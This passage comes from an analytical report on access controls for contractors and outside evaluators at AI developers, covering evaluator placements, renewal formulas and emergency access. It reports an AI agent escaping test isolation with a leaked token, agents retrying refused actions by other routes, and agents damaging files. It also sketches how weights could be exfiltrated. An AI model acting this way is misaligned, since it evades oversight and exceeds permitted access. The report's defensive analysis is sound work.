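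Controls on the testers' accounts would have changed very little. The testers were the right people, doing authorised work during the agreed period, so neither an expiry date nor an identity check would have stopped them. A scoped account limits what a tester can do on the developer's systems, but it doesn't restrict a test machine's connection to outside networks. Short-lived access tokens might have helped at one point. GPT-5.6 Sol used a token that another developer's agent had left in public, and a token that lasted an hour might have expired by then.

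A sponsor at Irregular would have believed, like everyone else, that the test was offline. A sponsor could have done somewhat more at UK AISI, where someone who had to justify the internet connection might have asked which sites the agents needed.

The missing control was network isolation. Irregular's test needed an environment with no route to the internet, and someone to confirm this from inside before each run. UK AISI's test needed at least a partial barrier, such as a list of approved download sites or a local copy of common tools. A barrier like this makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet, but the agents could still have had most of what they needed.

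Monitoring limited the damage at UK AISI. The test started on 25 July, and the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. A contract requiring notice within 24 hours would have given OpenAI about five more days to check its other partners for the same weakness.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing within weeks. The review would cover how it identifies higher-risk tests, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how it sets rules for isolation, credentials, monitoring and notification. It would also cover which events should end a run. Irregular paused its tests, added safeguards and started work on a white paper about containment.

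Later that month, OpenAI said in a statement about its model Astra that it would provide recommended security controls to outside partners that run higher-risk tests. It also paused its own work with Astra wherever that work didn't yet meet its stricter requirements. A recommendation is weaker than the rule OpenAI applied to itself. OpenAI could go further and require partners to show that their environment is isolated before it switches off a model's safeguards for them. This would delay some tests, and smaller evaluators would find it hardest to comply, so OpenAI could offer them a ready-made environment.

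### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI used the phrase "editorial independence". But two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

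By 15 October Anthropic had announced more generous terms for METR. According to CNA, it is developing three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
2. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
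3. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and roughly an employee's access. METR's six staff are in this tier.

Starting a new evaluator in the first tier is a reasonable security measure, just as a new contractor starts with an account that has limited access. The approval rule is harder to defend, because a company can protect its secrets by redacting specific passages and doesn't need the power to block the whole report.

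Financial ties also complicate the arrangement. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide notes an open letter in which several evaluators argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer under assessment. By that standard, Faculty is a poor choice for judging Anthropic's risks, though it could still do useful technical testing.

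### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's four agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower than the September pledge. METR will study misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

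Contact with staff is also restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

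Apollo's terms let it show readers the limits of its knowledge. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential details, but can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

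These rights are useful, and more than many outside testers have had, but they fall well short of an employee's access. An employee who hears something worrying can look it up or ask a colleague, while Apollo's team may have to go through OpenAI first.

### How a placement ends

Apollo and Transluce have fixed terms, so ordinary offboarding should be easy to plan. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. The developer has some power over the evaluator when it decides whether to renew, because a team that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism in its first report. A longer initial term would reduce that pressure, as would a promise, made before any findings exist, to renew unless there is a security problem.

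The published terms seem to deal mostly with access and publication, not with what happens if a developer ends a placement early. Brundage and colleagues want agreements to state when access can be expanded, restricted or revoked, and to provide independent mediation if the two sides disagree. A workable rule would let the developer suspend an account immediately if it suspects a leak, but require it to explain its reasons to the mediator within a few days. The evaluator should be free to announce the suspension, because otherwise a developer could stop an awkward investigation and call it a security measure.

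### Whether a sponsor compromises an independent tester

A contract engineer benefits from a sponsor who wants the work done and decides whether access should continue, but an evaluator's sponsor may work for the team being evaluated and prefer that certain questions go unasked. That sponsor can spoil a short test by answering requests slowly, without refusing any.

Testers can still criticize a company that helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) said of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had other work with Anthropic at the time and later got the deepest access of any evaluator there. In METR's study of four developers, the companies could decide which non-public evidence to release but, according to METR, had no editorial control. METR doesn't accept payment for this work,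 but it does take free access and tokens (credit for running the models), according to its *Featured Research*.

Published criticism is good evidence that an evaluator can speak freely, but it doesn't show what the evaluator decided not to request. In the forum discussion of model access, a METR employee wrote that the organisation wasn't very adversarial with developers day to day, and that there were powers it didn't use or didn't ask for. The employee didn't think this held the work back, because METR had editorial control. That may be right, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill is poorly placed to notice when it has become too accommodating.

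The developer's own staff also need protection. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But if employees think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less, even to an evaluator with excellent access. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, which would help if the company also stated in writing what employees may discuss.

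A developer can keep the useful part of sponsorship by splitting the sponsor's job. An employee in the security department can manage the evaluators' badges, laptops, end dates and offboarding. This person should have no stake in the model's release and no say over the evaluators' questions, interviews or conclusions. Requests for wider access can go to an approver outside the team being assessed, who must answer by a deadline, and a mediator can handle disputes over refusals.

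## Choosing how long, how broad and who approves

A deadline for answering requests saves the outsider's time but takes up the approver's. Most tight settings involve a similar tradeoff. If access lapses every week, somebody has to renew it 52 times a year, and if an account is very narrow, its user will keep asking for more access. A developer can roughly estimate the benefit and the extra work before choosing a setting.

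### A formula for the renewal interval

Suppose access lapses every *T* days unless the sponsor renews it, and each renewal costs *a* dollars in staff time. The work ends early at an average rate of *r* per day. Nobody reports a share *u* of those endings, so the access stays live until the next renewal, which is *T*/2 days away on average. If each lingering day costs *h* dollars in expected harm, the total cost per day is

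*a*/*T* + *r*·*u*·*h*·*T*/2.

The cost of renewals falls as *T* grows, while the cost of lingering access rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, −*a*/*T*² + *r*·*u*·*h*/2 = 0, so the best interval is

*T* = √(2*a*/(*r*·*u*·*h*)).

For example, the best renewal interval is about 21 days if a renewal costs $50, work ends about once every 90 days, a fifth of endings go unreported, and each day of access after the work ends costs $100.

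| Renewal every | Renewals, per day | Lingering access, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $7.14 | $0.78 | $7.92 |
| 21 days | $2.38 | $2.33 | $4.71 |
| 30 days | $1.67 | $3.33 | $5.00 |
| 90 days | $0.56 | $10.00 | $10.56 |

The exact interval doesn't matter much, since anything from two weeks to a month costs at most about 10% more than the minimum. If each day of lingering access costs $10,000 instead of $100, the best interval falls to about two days. The best interval shrinks with the square root of the harm, so a hundredfold increase in harm shortens it only tenfold.

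If a notice clause in the contract cuts unreported endings from 20% to 5%, the best interval doubles to 42 days and the daily total halves to $2.36.

The formula has three serious gaps. One is that it counts harm by the day, but with model weights the damage comes all at once.

It also treats accounts as independent, but a reorganisation can leave 50 contractors without an attentive sponsor on the same day, and a thief with one sponsor's login might be able to renew all 50 accounts.

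Some harms, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, have no defensible price. The developer can still use the formula in reverse to find the daily cost that its current renewal interval implies. With the other figures unchanged, renewing every 90 days is the best choice only if each day of lingering access costs about $6. A company that considers $6 too low for access to its fine-tuning cluster should renew more often.

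### How broad to make the account

A similar comparison works for scope. Suppose there is a probability *q* that an outsider will need some permission during a job of *D* days, and that asking for it later costs *c* dollars in delay and approval. Holding it from the start costs *h* dollars a day in expected harm. If the harm during a short window is small enough to ignore, the developer should include the permission from the start when

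*q*·*c* > *h*·*D*.

Suppose an outsider on a six-week job has a 50% chance of needing some test logs, and asking for access to them would cost $200. The expected cost of leaving the logs out of the initial access is then $100. If access to the logs carries an expected harm of $1 a day, or $42 over the job, the developer should include them. If the logs contain prompts that defeat the model's safeguards and the expected harm is $20 a day, the total is $840, and the outsider should have to ask for access.

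If faster approvals cut the cost of requesting access from $200 to $50, it becomes cheaper to leave out even the harmless logs. So a company that wants narrower accounts should probably speed up its approvals first.

### What happens when people approve too much

The renewal formula assumes that a sponsor always notices when work has finished, but frequent requests may make sponsors less careful. Suppose a sponsor who is asked every 21 days wrongly renews access for finished work one time in ten, but would do so half the time if asked every 12 days. When nobody reports that the work has ended, access then continues for an average of about 13 days with the 21-day interval and 18 days with the 12-day interval.

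Groll (2025) provides some evidence on how carefully people review access. In one round of a quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees, 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

The reviewers may still have been careful, because most of the permissions may have been correct. But in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024), ten specialists guessed, on average, that 22.8% of permissions at medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. If that held at this company, the reviewers caught at most about one excessive permission in 18.

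A survey in Groll's dissertation offers a plausible explanation. Reviewers tend to assume there was a reason for an existing permission because somebody already approved it. Probably nobody notices when a reviewer wrongly keeps a permission, whereas a colleague who wrongly loses one can't work and complains.

Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 102 people, mostly students of business computing and IT security, reviewed 160 permissions at an imaginary marketing department. Half the permissions were excessive, and participants had a document explaining what each team did. They took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision. They removed many of the excessive permissions, but 21.6% of the permissions they kept were excessive.

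The researchers preselected "accept" for a third of the participants, "reject" for another third and nothing for the rest. Both preselections saved time. Preselecting "reject" led participants to revoke more permissions, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate, because they also revoked more permissions that people needed. Letting contractors' access lapse by default is still sensible, but it won't make a sponsor who does respond any better informed.

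Speed didn't predict accuracy overall, but the six people who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77% on the study's accuracy measure, compared with 91% for all participants. Leaving every permission in place would have scored 87%, so the fastest reviewers did worse on average than no review. Both studies have authors who work for Nexis, a company that sells access-review software, which gives them some interest in showing that ordinary reviews go badly. The students also had no real colleagues to inconvenience by removing access.

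Evidence on approving AI agents' actions is more recent and more alarming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

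Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. A sponsor who sees three requests a month is also in a very different position from someone who sees 50 in an afternoon. Still, the decline within a session fits the idea that repeated prompts make people less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides similar evidence from real use. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it covers of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups).

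Ordinary users of Anthropic's agent approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger. But a plan at least gives them something to judge, which suggests an approver should review a contractor's whole task once and let software check each step against the approved task.

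Software approvals are vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. After Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check and Anthropic strengthened it, the check still missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 20% chance of getting through in three attempts and about 52% in ten. An access system should therefore pass a request to a person after a few refusals.

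The refusal also has to cover the purpose, not just one way of achieving it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several of an agent's requests and watching it try another approach. A contractor may innocently do the same. If an approver refuses access to production logs because they contain customer data, the approver should give that reason, or the contractor may ask a different approver for last night's backup.

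None of this evidence comes from approvals for contractors at frontier AI companies. Developers don't seem to publish how many access requests they refuse, how long people wait, or how often sponsors renew access for work that has finished. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that stricter security for its research environments brought "great cost and delays". The company estimates that monitoring models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, but it gives no comparable figure for the time its staff and contractors spend getting access.

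### Why people go round the rules

Some people avoid slow controls. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Their decisions depended largely on the burdens and benefits they expected for themselves. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance falls, so a company should use this limited willingness where it matters most.

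*Comply or die is dead* supports part of this with interviews of 126 employees, who mostly explained their rule-breaking as a conflict between security and getting work done. Interviews are good evidence of people's reasons, but they can't establish a threshold, such as how many requests a week a contractor will tolerate before breaking the rules.

Sharing a login is perhaps the most damaging way around the controls on outsiders, because it lets several people use access that a sponsor approved for one. In hospital interviews reported in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened. Most interviewees thought people would do it because they were short of time or had no computer to hand.

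*How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information* describes a similar problem at clinical-trial sites. Staff often used one password for all the protected files, and the sites generally didn't remove people from the access list when a trial ended. At a labelling firm, a new worker who waits three days for an account has a reason to borrow a colleague's. Giving new workers accounts the same day might prevent more sharing than adding another warning to the contract.

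### Emergency access

Some work can't wait for an approver, such as fixing a storage fault that threatens a training run at 3 a.m. Emergency or "break-glass" access lets someone override the normal controls and answer for it afterwards. In health care, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the user must give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later.

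Access rules can be fairly narrow. *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* describes a scheme for patient records in which a named emergency team sets the start and end times of access. Medical staff can read the records, but they can add treatment information only if the team allocates extra time.

For an AI developer, a reasonable version would work like this:

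- A small on-call group of employees holds the emergency permission. If only a contractor understands the broken system, an employee who can follow the work opens the session and watches.
- The system alerts security staff immediately and records every command somewhere the user can't edit.
- The access ends after an hour or two, and staff then replace any passwords or keys that the user saw.
- Somebody outside the team reviews the session on the next working day.
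- The permission covers restarting or repairing a system. It doesn't cover exporting model weights, which is hardly ever the way to fix an urgent fault.

Emergency access can become the normal route because it is faster. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records. It is hard to believe that half of the records involved a real emergency. Checking 50,000 records at five minutes each would take almost 4,200 hours, and staff who see that nobody checks have little reason to go back to the slower route.

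Part of the remedy for overused emergency access is to fix the ordinary approval process. If on-call engineers use emergency access every weekend because no approver works on Sundays, the company needs a Sunday approver. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* says the manager's duties include making routine access automatic and keeping break-glass (emergency) access "exceptional". This describes what OpenAI wants to build and doesn't show how often its staff use emergency access now.

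### When the access system fails

Attackers have good reason to target a system that issues every access grant. OpenAI's version is called AccessManager, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* adds that GPT-4 suggests roles to users, and people check in case it suggests the wrong one.

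An attacker who controls such a system can create a grant, extend one that is about to lapse, or add an accomplice to the list of approvers, all without stealing a contractor's password. The records would then show properly approved access, so an investigator who compared the attacker's activity with the grants would find nothing wrong.

The developer can reduce this risk by making the most sensitive systems check approvals themselves. Two approvers could each sign a request with their own hardware key, and the weight store could verify both signatures before granting access. The access system would carry the approvals but couldn't forge them. Changes to the access system's rules should also need two people, and a copy of its log should go to a system with different administrators.

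An outage causes the opposite problem, because nobody can get a new window. People with two-hour grants stop work within two hours, while those with 30-day grants may not notice until their next renewal. If 200 people lose four hours each, the company loses 800 hours of work. A training job that needs a fresh token every hour may also stop halfway through, and the automated test that would have caught a bad checkpoint won't run.

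An outage can also leave old access in place if the access system has to send a removal command when a grant expires. Putting the end time in the credential is safer, because the server can then reject it after that time even when the access system is down. Emergency access must also work during an outage, perhaps through hardware keys kept in a safe. OpenAI wants its identity systems run as a "mission-critical platform", which is sensible when so much work depends on them.

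### A six-week engagement

Suppose a contractor spends six weeks labelling data for a coding model. In weeks three to five, the contractor also runs fine-tuning jobs. In week four, a new checkpoint fails in the system that compresses weights to run on cheaper chips, and the contractor needs to find out why.

Using the earlier figures, if each day that labelling access stays open after it is no longer needed costs $10, the best renewal interval is about 67 days, so one grant can cover the whole engagement. If each such day of fine-tuning access costs $100, the best interval is about 21 days, which is the length of that task. The formula is not useful for the weight-processing system, because a single session could be enough to copy a model.

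| Setting | Labelling, weeks 1–6 | Fine-tuning, weeks 3–5 | Weight processing, once in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One project's task page; submit examples, no bulk downloads | Start jobs from an approved template on reviewed data; no checkpoint files | Run the compression tool on one checkpoint and read its error messages |
| Window | Six weeks | Three weeks, with eight-hour sessions on request | One two-hour session |
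| Sponsor | Labelling project's lead | Engineer who will use the tuned model | The same engineer |
| Approver | Software, using a signed list of workers | Owner of the training cluster for the whole task; software for each session | Security employee outside the fine-tuning team |
| Logging | Author, time and version of each example | Data version, settings and resulting checkpoint for each job | Every command and the amount of data sent out, with an employee watching |
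| Removal check | Test that the login fails; close shared folders | Look for leftover keys, scheduled jobs and open sessions | Within an hour, confirm that the session has closed and left no keys or copies |

The contractor should be able to train only on reviewed data. Without that limit, permission to write examples and permission to train, which look harmless separately, would together let the contractor train on examples no one else has seen.

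In a broader version of the weight-processing session, the error messages turn out to be vague, so the approver gives the contractor a full command line on the server and leaves the other settings unchanged. Without an egress limit, the contractor can send out a 250-gigabyte four-bit copy of a one-terabyte checkpoint over a one-gigabit connection in about 33 minutes. The employee watching might notice. If not, the access window still closes on time and the removal check finds no leftover keys, but the contractor has a usable copy of the model.

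Extending the window to five days while keeping the scope narrow would do less damage. Someone who stole the login could run the compression tool many times and waste chip time, but couldn't take the weights if the tool was properly restricted.

### Alternatives to giving an outsider access

If the company hired the contractor as an employee, it could check the person's background itself and wouldn't depend on a vendor to report that the person had left. But recruitment can easily take longer than a six-week job, and an employee can also misuse access or have a login stolen. Hiring makes more sense when the need for sensitive access will continue for a year or more.

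An employee could run the week-four session for the contractor. The contractor would write a test script, and an engineer who understands compression would read it, run it and send back the error messages with any sensitive details removed. This might take the engineer three hours, and the contractor would never have access to the server. An engineer who can't follow the script adds little protection, as with Microsoft's digital escorts.

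If the problem keeps coming back, the company could redesign the task so that contractors repair the compression software using a small public model in the same file format. An automated test would then run the reviewed repair on the real checkpoint. If the redesign takes 40 hours of staff time and each supervised session takes five, replacing eight sessions would save as much time as the redesign took. The redesign would also lower the risk of theft. An employee will still have to investigate faults that appear only in the full-sized model.

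Bringing work in-house is a poor substitute for independent evaluation, because the evaluator's independence is part of what the developer needs. A structured interface or a secure reading room is a better way to give outside evaluators access.
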